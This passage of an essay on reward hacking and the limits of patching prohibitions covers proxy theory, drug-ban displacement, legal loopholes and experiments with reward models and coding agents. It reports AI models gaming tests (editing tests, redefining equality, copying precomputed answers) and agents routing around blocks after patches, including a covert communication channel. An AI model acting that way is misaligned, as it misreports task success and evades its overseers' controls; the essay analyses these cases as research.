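Their other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot can behave in any way that improves the proxy. It could sacrifice a great deal of company for a tiny gain in meals, so switching it off immediately gives the best available guarantee. Replacing the proxy does help if the robot never wastes resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. She can then put the J attributes that currently matter most into the proxy, where an attribute matters more if a unit of resources spent on it would add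 more welfare. The robot's changes are guaranteed to help for a while, and she updates the proxy when the ranking changes. In the care home, the manager would notice that company had become scarce and add it to the proxy.

Combining both remedies gives a stronger result. If the proxy always contains the attributes that matter most and least, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state, given some standard assumptions about the shapes of the utility function and the resource limit. This supports patching as a continuing process, but it assumes that the person knows how much each attribute matters and that the robot never interferes with her updates. Arbital's happiness example ended when the second assumption failed.

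### When a proxy cannot be gamed

A proxy doesn't have to match the true objective exactly to be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the true objective ranks them the other way round. If a proxy is unhackable, improving its score can never make things worse by the true objective.

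One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but no combination of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to the owner. In this example, a designer can safely leave out one room but not two.

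That safety depends on the robot following fixed plans. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days and not others. If it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic every other day, it averages 1.5 points for the owner and 0.5 on the proxy. If it cleans only the attic, every day, it averages 1 point on both. The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all those within some small distance of a given policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies in exactly the same order as the true objective or be indifferent between them. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't avoid this result. For finite sets of policies, they prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists, although it may not be the one the designers wrote.

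This matters for the union rule because forbidding actions also restricts the available policies. But if designers forbid an action everywhere, the optimizer can still mix the remaining actions in any proportions, so the theorem still applies to the remaining policies. It stops applying only if the prohibitions drastically reduce the options, for example to a finite number of fixed plans.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it misranks are ones the optimizer would never find, or excellent ones it undervalues. They stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of guarantee but doesn't show that harm will occur.

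A perfect objective is not enough if the optimizer predicts the consequences of its actions badly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the analysis to world models, which predict what each action will lead to. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. The paper proves that on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable for any model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking. It also finds that, on a finite set, the conditions guaranteeing an unhackable proxy don't guarantee an unexploitable model. This is a problem for boundary definitions such as Dalrymple's piercing, because applying them requires predicting what an action will do to a person.

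The same paper corrects the theorem about finite sets, which fails if the policies differ along only one dimension, such as how often the robot cleans the attic. An objective can then only increase with cleaning, decrease with it or stay constant, so any useful proxy ranks the policies either exactly as the true objective does or in the opposite order. The theorem still holds in ordinary cases.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a weaker guarantee for optimizers that plan only a limited distance ahead. For a given tolerance, it derives a "safe horizon" within which exploitation can't exceed that tolerance. Limiting planning in this way would exclude some slow harms, such as making people dependent on a service in order to withdraw it years later, but it would also exclude slow benefits.

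### A small gap can still be close

If a gap must remain, making it tiny may not keep the optimizer away from it, for geometric reasons. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied why tiny changes to an image can fool image classifiers that are almost always right. They replaced images with points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and asked how far a typical point is from the nearest misclassified point.

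The answer depends on how the errors are arranged, and the arrangement that keeps them farthest away is a single cap, like the ice around one pole. If the cap covers a fraction m of the surface, its average distance from a random point is about

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − m) / √n

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For m = 0.01 it gives 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. In 10,000 dimensions, √n is 100, so a cap with 1% of the surface lies about 0.023 from a typical point, and a cap with a millionth of the surface lies about 0.048 away. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

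Shrinking the cap 10,000-fold therefore only doubles its distance. If each new boundary definition halved the gap, that would take about 13 definitions. Moving the cap 0.1 away would take about 70, because it would have to cover less than 10⁻²³ of the surface. The distance grows this slowly because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever pole one chooses, and even a very small cap extends nearly to the equator. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer on average.

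This applies to the gap between prohibitions only by analogy. Points would stand for actions, the cap for the gap, and distance for how much the optimizer must alter a permitted plan to reach a harmful one. But there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two plans, actions aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and an optimizer moves towards higher scores, not towards the nearest gap. How much the geometry explains is disputed even for images. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives a similar result for classifiers on a sphere, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that sphere geometry probably doesn't explain practical errors by itself, because real data may lie near a much simpler, lower-dimensional surface.

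Experiments with spheres show that random testing can make a gap look empty when it isn't. Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points. When they searched deliberately, they found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. An optimizer could find such errors too, because it doesn't search at random.

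Gilmer and colleagues also found a case where the gap closed. A simpler network, whose structure suited the task, classifies every point correctly if and only if each of 500 numbers lies within a certain range. After training on a million examples, it also made no errors on 20 million random points, although 325 of the numbers were out of range. After training on 50 million, all 500 were within range, so they could be certain that no errors remained.

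## What has happened when lawmakers widened their prohibitions?

To support his argument, Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that when lawmakers outlaw a profitable strategy, people who expect no penalty for keeping to the letter of the law very often switch to a neighbouring strategy that barely complies. Katz and Sandroni give an example from company law in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (2022). In many US states, a company may not pay the damages of an officer who has breached his duties to it, but it can often buy insurance that pays them, sometimes from its own subsidiary.

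Examples like this show that evasion happens, but not how often a wider prohibition stops it. Drug law is a better test, because lawmakers widened their bans on known dates and laboratories have counted the drugs that appeared afterwards. Some bans name single substances, others cover a class of chemically related drugs, and a few cover anything with a given effect. Producers have responded to bans with "new psychoactive substances", which imitate the effects of banned drugs. The United Nations has counted 1,446 since 2008, according to *Genotoxic Potential of Metodesnitazene and Etodesnitazene*.

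### Synthetic cannabinoids

Synthetic cannabinoids are drugs that imitate cannabis. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, counted how often toxicologists found these and other drugs in people whose deaths coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland reported to a national programme. They compared the counts with Chinese bans as well as British ones, because most new substances on the British market came from China. The table shows the most common synthetic cannabinoid in each year from 2018 to 2021, labelled A to D.

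| Detections in deaths | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| All synthetic cannabinoids | 69 | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

China banned A by name in 2018. Detections of A fell by 90% the next year, but B and C took its place. *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic* describes how seizures of C rose after B and a similar drug came under international control. Each ban worked on the drug it named, but the total was higher in 2021 than in 2018.

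In May 2021, China banned many families of synthetic cannabinoids at once, and detections in British deaths fell from 112 to 14 in the first full year. Of those 14, 11 were of drugs covered by the new ban and three were not. *Novel Psychoactive Substances*, a 2017 review, had predicted that control of whole classes "will most likely put an end to this strategy" of replacing one banned drug with another. Judging by these deaths, the prediction was nearly right.

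Germany adopted a class law in 2016 and amended it in 2019, but variants with features missing from the law's list followed, according to *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material*. The same paper reports that the number of new substances appearing in Europe each year had declined, to 46 in 2020, and attributes most of the decline to changes in the law. Class bans seem to have slowed the appearance of new drugs without stopping it.

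Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the British figures because the British, Chinese and UN bans came too close together to separate their effects, and they acknowledge that prices, policing and users' tastes may also have changed. Laboratories find only the drugs they test for. They already tested for A to D, so the fall in those drugs is probably real, but a drug newly designed to escape a ban is the least likely to be on their list. The three detections outside the ban are therefore a minimum.

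Cannabis itself appeared in 511 deaths in 2021 and 512 in 2022, so there is no sign that users who died had switched back to it. They may have switched to something else, and an earlier British case suggests that a replacement can be more harmful than the banned drug. In 2006 the UK banned ketamine, an anaesthetic also used recreationally. Sellers then marketed legal replacements that were more potent and lasted longer, and Rock and colleagues link these to more severe poisonings.

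### Fentanyls

Fentanyl is an opioid painkiller, 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, that doctors prescribe and traffickers sell illegally. Its chemical relatives, called analogues, range from weaker than fentanyl to far stronger. Until 2018, the US government banned analogues one at a time or prosecuted sellers under a 1986 law that covers unlisted drugs. Under that law, prosecutors had to prove that a drug was substantially similar to a banned one in both structure and effect. Requiring both tests is the reverse of the union rule, because the law doesn't cover a drug that fails even one of them.

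In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily banned every substance related to fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, unless another rule already covered it. The class contains thousands of substances, some of which may not exist yet. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

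The main official evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) found 7,058 law enforcement reports of analogues that no rule banned by name in 2016 and 2017, and only 787 in 2018 and 2019, a fall of 89%. But the DEA had banned 11 analogues by name shortly before the class order, and the later figure leaves out 5,065 reports of those 11. If the earlier figure includes them, as it appears to, the like-for-like fall is from 7,058 to 5,852, or 17%. GAO did not determine the cause, but DEA officials credited the class order, the named bans and China's class ban.

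Total harm rose, with the death rate from fentanyl overdoses in the United States going from 5.7 per 100,000 people in 2016 to 21.6 in 2021, according to *Fact vs. fiction*. In 2018, deaths involving fentanyl increased while deaths involving its analogues decreased. But federal trafficking cases rose for both between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* shows an increase from 895 to 3,639 for fentanyl and from 126 to 348 for analogues. It lists two cases in 2019 and one in 2020 for substances that only the class order banned. Fentanyl deaths were already rising before the order, so the order may not have caused the increase. It may only have removed the legal advantage that analogues had over fentanyl, which traffickers already knew how to sell.

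Drugs outside the class also appeared. Nitazenes are opioids with a structure unrelated to fentanyl's, so the 2018 order does not cover them. A Swiss company first made them in the 1950s as possible painkillers, but no country approved them. *Nitazenes* reports that the first one to spread widely did so in 2019. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* counts 30 that the UN's early warning system has recently recorded. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* links the rise of such opioids to the American and Chinese class bans. The timing fits, though Rock and colleagues also connect the spread of nitazenes in Britain in 2023 with a shortage of Afghan heroin.

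China's class ban on fentanyls took effect in May 2019. US officials describe it as slightly broader than the American one. GAO counted seizures of fentanyl and its analogues that were being brought into the United States.

| Seizures at US ports of entry | Fiscal year 2018 | Fiscal year 2020, first ten months |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 352 | 10 |
| From Mexico | 220 | 669 |
| Both | 572 | 679 |

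Criminal organizations in Mexico had started making more fentanyl themselves by 2018, so some of this shift would probably have happened anyway. Seizures from China also began falling well before the ban, perhaps because Chinese manufacturers expected it or because American inspectors improved their methods. The figures count the number of seizures, not the amount seized, and do not separate fentanyl from its analogues.

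British deaths don't clearly show that the 2019 class ban on fentanyls worked either. Toxicologists found carfentanil, an extremely strong fentanyl analogue, in 51 deaths in 2017. China banned it by name that year, and it did not appear again. Most of the decline in new opioids had therefore happened before the class ban.

The American ban also hinders useful actions. Health officials doubted that they could evaluate the whole class, and some of the substances in it may be harmless or medically useful. The DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the banned substances, but scientists told GAO that getting every approval for drugs in the strictest category could take more than a year. Civil rights groups objected that people could go to prison over harmless substances.

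A bill introduced in Congress in 2019 would instead have banned opioids based on the reaction in the body that produces their effects. This ban would plausibly have covered the nitazenes, but its definition also included morphine.

### Britain's ban by effect

The UK had already tried banning drugs by their effect. Since May 2016, its Psychoactive Substances Act has prohibited people from importing, distributing or selling any psychoactive substance not covered by other laws, unless the government has exempted it. Policing minister Mike Penning had promised that the law would "put an end to the game of cat and mouse" between the government and the makers of new drugs, according to *Remember ministers said a blanket ban on anything psychoactive* (2018).

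The open trade collapsed. The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked* reports that 31 shops closed and another 332 stopped selling the drugs, and that deaths from new substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017. Adult use also fell, mostly among those aged 16 to 24. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* concluded that the law had achieved most of its main aims.

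The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures* reports that some of the trade continued through street dealers, who sold the drugs at higher prices and potency. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, notes that new substances kept appearing and that use of synthetic cannabinoids remained high among homeless people and prisoners. The campaign group Transform notes in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) that the review could not establish whether drug use as a whole had fallen, because adults may have moved to other banned drugs. The review compared outcomes before and after the law took effect, so it could not separate the law's effects from those of other changes.

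The post-mortem counts are harder to reconcile with the promise. Synthetic cannabinoids were detected 19 times in 2016 and 69 times in 2017. Better testing may explain some of the increase, but drugs A to D all spread while the Act was in force and selling them was already illegal in Britain. The Act left almost no gap on paper, but it did less to remove these drugs than China's narrower ban, probably because Chinese authorities could stop production.

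The Act has a small gap. Rock and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to a substance until somebody has shown that the substance is psychoactive, and nobody had shown this for one of the cannabinoids detected in 2022. As with the rule against tricking the old man out of his house, somebody still has to recognize which cases the definition covers.

Stimulants show how hard it is to measure displacement. Detections of new stimulants fell from 114 in 2015 to about 40 a year afterwards, while detections of cocaine rose from 502 to 1,779 by 2022. Rock and colleagues suggest that the Act sent users back to cocaine, which may be more lethal. But China had banned 116 new substances seven months before the Act, which may explain part of the fall in new stimulants. Cocaine detections had also more than doubled between 2011 and 2015, before either law. Their later rise of about 1,280 was roughly 17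 times the fall in new stimulants, and displacement could account for it only if far more users switched than had been dying, or if cocaine killed them much more often.

### Loopholes that better wording can't remove

Lawyers usually blame loopholes on a mismatch between a rule's text and its purpose. The nitazenes fit this account, because the 2018 order was meant to prevent opioid deaths but its text covered only relatives of fentanyl. The legal scholar Leo Katz argues in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) that most loopholes instead arise for the same reason that votes can be manipulated. The chair of a meeting can often change which proposal wins by adding or withdrawing another proposal. According to a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, every reasonable voting rule has this weakness. Katz thinks a law that weighs several criteria is like a vote among those criteria, so a person can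 change the verdict on one action by changing which other actions are available.

Katz and Sandroni prove this. They treat a legal system as a function that takes a person's available options and returns the legal ones. Suppose criminals threaten a man to make him help rob a bank.

| His options | Legal options |
|---|---|
| Help with the robbery, or suffer severe pain | Both |
| Help with the robbery, or lose a manuscript he treasures | Only losing the manuscript |
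| Suffer severe pain, or lose the manuscript | Both, since only he is affected |

No single score for each option can produce these verdicts. If the law permitted whichever option scored highest, helping would tie with pain, and pain would tie with losing the manuscript. Helping would then tie with losing the manuscript, but in the second row it doesn't.

Now suppose he has all three options. If the law forbids helping, he can make it legal by first putting the manuscript where nobody can destroy it, so that he can only suffer the pain or help. If the law permits helping, a man who can only help or lose his manuscript can make helping legal by introducing a threat of pain. Either way, he gets around the law openly, without lying. Katz and Sandroni prove that a legal system is immune to both moves only if all its verdicts follow from a single ranking of all possible options. They think no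 reasonable system meets this condition, because the law has to respond to how badly each person would be hurt.

The proof shows that such manoeuvres exist, but not that they are common or easy to carry out. Arranging to be threatened with severe pain is an unattractive option. A more practical version occurs in bankruptcy, when a debtor moves money into assets that creditors can't take, such as a pension, and then has nothing left to pay them with.

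Another possible explanation for loopholes is that people like to appear to support norms while evading them, as economist Robin Hanson suggests in *More Random Hypocrisy*. If he is right, some loopholes survive because nobody in power really wants to close them, whereas engineers trying to prevent a catastrophe would.

### Judging by purpose

Lawmakers often respond to evasion with rules that refer to a law's purpose. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority disregard a transaction that complies with the letter of tax law but is mainly meant to gain an advantage lawmakers did not intend. Some rules of this kind are narrower, such as the United States' ban on splitting a cash transaction into small amounts to stay below the reporting threshold. A similar rule could apply to an optimizer that kept each leak of information just under an infiltration limit.

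Rules about purpose can cover schemes nobody has thought of, but they make it harder to know in advance what is allowed. Suppose a father pays 40% tax on £10,000 a year of dividends, and his daughter would pay 20%. If he gives her the dividends each year, he usually still owes the tax. If he gives her the shares, she owes it, and the family saves £2,000 a year. Katz and Sandroni describe this as a standard way to reduce tax. Under a rule about purpose, whether it works could depend on whether a judge thinks the father meant to be generous or to avoid tax.

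The American law on analogues has a similar problem, because juries must decide whether a drug is "substantially similar" to a banned one. Federal officials told GAO that juries could reach different conclusions about the same substance. The officials preferred the class ban partly because it made verdicts more predictable and required fewer expert witnesses, even though its fixed list of chemical changes is easier to design around.

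Katz and Sandroni doubt that rules against evasion can ever eliminate it. A court can deny self-defence to someone who deliberately gave up his chance to escape before killing an attacker. But a killer could instead choose to meet his attacker somewhere with no exit, and if the law also covers that choice, he can start earlier still. Katz and Sandroni prove that evasion becomes impossible only when the law is "strict", meaning that each action is always legal or always illegal, whatever the alternatives. Under a strict law, killing in self-defence would always be legal or always be a crime. Judges also struggle to appeal to a law's purpose when the law balances several aims with no fixed ranking.

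A union rule that permanently classifies every action as forbidden or permitted is strict in this sense, because an optimizer can't make a forbidden action permitted by changing the available alternatives. But the rule is no longer strict once a boundary definition makes exceptions. For example, if a surgeon may operate on a patient who consents, an optimizer that aims to operate can remove her other treatment options and then ask for her consent. Dropping the exception would prevent this, but it would also forbid surgery.

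### How lawbreakers differ from an optimizer

Yudkowsky calls law-abiding people a poor analogy for algorithms, and drug traffickers are a worse one. A ban leaves an action available to traffickers but adds a penalty, the risk of prison and seizure, which they will accept if the profit is high enough. American traffickers who sold more fentanyl and British users who turned to cocaine were breaking existing laws, not finding gaps in new ones. An AI system whose forbidden actions are unavailable could not do this, so these cases probably understate what prohibitions can achieve when they are enforced completely.

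Traffickers also compete with one another, so when Chinese suppliers withdrew, Mexican organizations could take their customers. Stopping a single optimizer leaves no rival to serve the same demand. The difference is smaller if the optimizer can build or hire other agents, or if many developers run similar systems.

The drug cases also make prohibitions look more effective than they would be against a stronger optimizer, because the traffickers' search for substitutes was weak. *Old Drugs and New Challenges* reports that as regulators banned more fentanyl analogues, illicit producers seem to have turned to old pharmaceutical research instead of inventing new drugs. Britain's most common synthetic cannabinoid changed about once a year, which gave governments time to respond. A more capable optimizer could compare thousands of substitutes before acting, and might choose one that no laboratory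 tests for.

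## What do experiments show when learning systems are patched?

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed letting an AI work out the general rule behind its patches, a step lawmakers take themselves when they replace a list of banned drugs with a banned class. In his example, a cleaning robot rushing through its work knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. She adds patches for blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases, and for black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggested that the robot could treat these patches as examples and infer what they have in common, instead of obeying each one separately. He noted that even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase anywhere and in any light. He hoped that an AI with enough varied patches would infer restrictions unlike any of them, such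 as a rule against imprisoning small children.

Under the union rule, five patches protect vases of five colours. A robot that inferred the right rule from the first two patches would stop breaking vases of any colour, so learning could extend protection much faster than adding definitions does. But several rules usually fit the same patches, which makes the right one hard to infer.

### Which rule does the learner infer?

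Suppose the owner has written patches for white, blue and red vases. All three rules below fit them.

| Inferred rule | What the robot does to a plate in its way | What it does to a green vase whose pieces it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Break no vases | Breaks it | Spares it |
| Break nothing in the shop | Spares it | Spares it |
| Break nothing if the owner will find out | Spares it unless it can hide the pieces | Breaks it |

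The owner can't tell which rule the robot has learned by adding more patches about vases. A patch about a plate would show the robot that a rule about vases is too narrow. But patches for breakages she has seen can never rule out "break nothing if the owner will find out", because she found out about all of them. To rule it out, she would have to foresee a hidden breakage and forbid it in advance. Armstrong similarly worried that an AI might simply learn to manipulate the person who supplies the patches.

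One commenter on his proposal was more optimistic because neural networks generalize well to images they have never seen, even when they have enough parameters to memorize their training examples. A rule with an exception for green vases is more complicated than a rule about all vases, so such a network may be unlikely to learn the exception. If the AI also has to estimate what people want, and its estimate varies smoothly, then it will also rate actions that closely resemble heavily penalized ones as bad. The commenter did not know whether this would hold for much more capable systems.

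Another commenter replied that the argument works only if the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. When people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits everything it has seen is often to get the button pressed, which isn't what they want.

One reader also thought the vase patches were unrealistically narrow. A boy whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things, and the reader expected engineers to write patches that were just as general. The boy may be a misleading comparison because, as Yudkowsky points out, the one word "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of molecules. Someone who already has the concept can learn from a few examples which substances to avoid, but a learner without it needs examples that mark the set's boundary in every direction, and people are unlikely to supply them all. Yudkowsky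 adds that an AI with a complete grasp of human values would need only one instruction, to do the task but not in a low-value way.

Language models weaken part of this argument, because they learn words like "poisonous" from human writing before anybody patches them and can often state what people meant. The evidence comes from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found that OpenAI's model o3 often did this on programming tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 once wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring system had already computed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that testers asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably said yes.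 At least sometimes, o3 had the right concept and did not act on it, so a learner can fail even when it can identify the rule behind the patches.

### Learned judges and their shared errors

Developers already use a version of Armstrong's idea. A *reward model* learns to score a language model's responses from pairs of responses labeled with the one people preferred, adjusting its scores until they predict those preferences. In the usual formula, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, so the language model acts as an optimizer and the reward model's mistakes are the gap it can exploit.

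An ensemble of judges should help if the judges make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on three tasks: answering as a helpful assistant, summarizing online posts, and writing summaries that stay true to a news article. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then turned each model into a judge five times with different seeds, giving 25 judges of each size.

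The judges were about equally accurate on familiar data, but disagreed about the responses an optimizer produced. Given 16 candidate responses, two judges built on different base models chose different winners more than half the time, both on the assistant task and on summaries of online posts. Judges built on the same base model agreed more often, so they were worse at catching one another's errors.

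Eisenstein and colleagues then combined judges in groups of five. In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of each post, the judges picked the best, and a larger judge compared it with the original model's output. Summaries picked by a single judge beat the original on 85.3% of posts. This rose to 87.3% with five judges that shared a base model and to 90% with five that had separate base models. The best ensemble therefore failed about a third less often than a single judge.

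The experiments also compared several ways of combining the judges' scores. Taking the lowest score is closest to the union rule, because one unfavourable judge is enough to reject a response. This did slightly better than averaging for the smaller judges on one task, but worse overall. A likely reason is overblocking, since the lowest of five noisy scores will often reject a good response.

The ensembles did not end reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that the language models developed under every judge, and under the ensemble too:

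- On the assistant task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human-rated examples.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contain an error.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the language model far from the examples the judges learned from, where all the judges extrapolate wrongly in the same way. In terms of the counting model, the ensemble closed many of the routes on which the judges differ but left open those that all of them miss.

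Five separate base models take a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys several, including one that puts many small scoring layers on a single shared network and another that gives each judge its own small set of extra parameters. The second resisted reward hacking better in a direct comparison. Both save compute by sharing the base model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that the base model was the most useful part to vary.

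More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using other models' judgments as the reward instead of the correct answers. With one evaluator, the model's accuracy improved at first and then collapsed as training continued. An ensemble of evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The ensemble's score kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, so the model seems to have learned ways of writing that all the evaluators scored highly.

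A system can exploit a judge without being retrained. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a tool for finding defects whose written instructions were revised automatically to score better with an AI judge. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the tool's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rated highly, but the tool's precision in finding defects did not change.

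### What replaces a closed exploit?

Wahi distinguishes a system that adapts to a fixed evaluator from one that adapts to each repair as developers keep repairing the evaluator. The second case is closer to the happiness example, in which programmers repeatedly patched an AI. AI companies now do something similar when they train coding agents.

These agents practise on real faults in open-source software, and earn a reward if the repaired program passes its tests. The correct repair is often somewhere the agent can reach. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that found it in a project's version history, in files left over from building the software, and in a second copy of the source code. The developers removed all of these and protected the tests from tampering. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) adds that an agent with network access could download a newer release of the same software and compare it with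 the faulty one. Its developers used a "hack agent" to try the known routes and search for new ones until it found no exploit in any environment. This is better than replaying old exploits, but any exploits the hack agent cannot find will remain.

Other tests still accept incorrect repairs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an AI attacker tried to write incorrect repairs that would pass the tests. With a single attempt at each task, it succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from one widely used set, 9 of 112 from another and 2 of 62 from a third. Another AI then wrote stricter tests in a loop to block the exploits. Each new test first had to accept the known correct repair, which guards against one form of overblocking.

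The best evidence in favour of patching comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gave frontier models tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting the environment. Hardening the environment cut exploits by nearly nine-tenths, from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Separating the model from the scoring process helped most, followed by limiting its access to files. However, the models had not trained in the hardened environment, so the result doesn't show what they would have learned to do there.

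Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, examined what happens when training continues after each patch. They built 72 simulated environments, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers or companies had later closed. They removed the later amendments and trained a language model to propose strategies that scored well under the original rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Another AI model simulated each strategy's consequences and scored it.

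Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch against it in plain English and added it to the rules. After that, any strategy that violated the patch earned nothing. Other strategies earned between 0 and 1 for their rank within the current group, plus 1 if they beat the best score so far and 0.5 if they didn't. The model therefore had a strong incentive to find new strategies that the rules permitted.

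In the 32 historical environments, a model trained under a growing list of patches rediscovered loopholes matching 61% of the real amendments. The same model, given the same list but no further training, matched 43%. Training under the list led the model to many new loopholes, which the list alone did not do.

Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical environments.

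| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that patching does not reach a stable result. But the number of loopholes found doesn't measure how many remain or how high they score. Every environment reached its best score by round 50, and three did so within the first dozen or so rounds. The pass rate in the last round was 0% in four environments and 17% in the fifth. If the pass rate is the share of strategies that broke no patch, as it appears to be, the patches were by then stopping almost everything the model wrote. They seem to have made the remaining loopholes lower-scoring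 and harder to find without eliminating them.

Many of the later strategies reused the earlier mechanism, reworded to suit the patches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that named the visible source of reward but did not address the mechanism, much like a rule against white vases. In the drug patent environment, the mechanism changed but the end, keeping cheap copies off the market, stayed the same. Under American law, a drug company that sues a maker of cheap copies can delay the copy's approval for 30 months, and companies used to obtain several delays in a row. The first patch in the simulation limited them to one, as Congress did in 2003. Later patches restricted payments to rivals for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court exposed to antitrust challenge in 2013, and then limited extending protection through slightly altered versions of a drug, a restriction Congress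 has debated but not enacted. The model may have been partly reproducing this history, since its training text probably included accounts of it.

Raising the penalties made little difference. A typical scoring rule gave a point for every 1,000 views of a social media post and took away 100 if the platform suspended the account. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones. As on the travel website, a bigger penalty does not change the score of a plan that avoids the penalty.

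These experiments simulated institutions, and AI models wrote the patches and judged most of the results. Liu and colleagues found that the judge that matched strategies to real amendments agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. They describe their findings as evidence for a mechanism, not a measure of real-world damage. Human lawmakers might write better patches than the AI models did.

Similar sequences have occurred during real training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that after the developers of the Qwen models blocked some of their agents' access to the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands. It also reports that OpenAI patched an internal system its agents had been misusing to communicate, and that within days the agents found another way to use the same system. These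 incidents were not controlled experiments, but they don't depend on a simulator.

### How often do frontier models exploit their tests?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without guessing a model's intentions, by using programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. It takes existing tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written description, for example by requiring a function to return 3 when the correct answer is 2. Models are instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass is a cheat. The benchmark has 349 larger tasks, which involve repairing real software, and 103 smaller ones. Each comes in two versions, one with a single wrong test and one with two tests that contradict each other.

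OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger tasks with a single wrong test and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the smaller tasks with a single wrong test, it cheated on only 2.9%. The models cheated by editing the tests, writing code that recognized a particular test, making their code give different answers on successive calls, or redefining equality so that any comparison succeeded.

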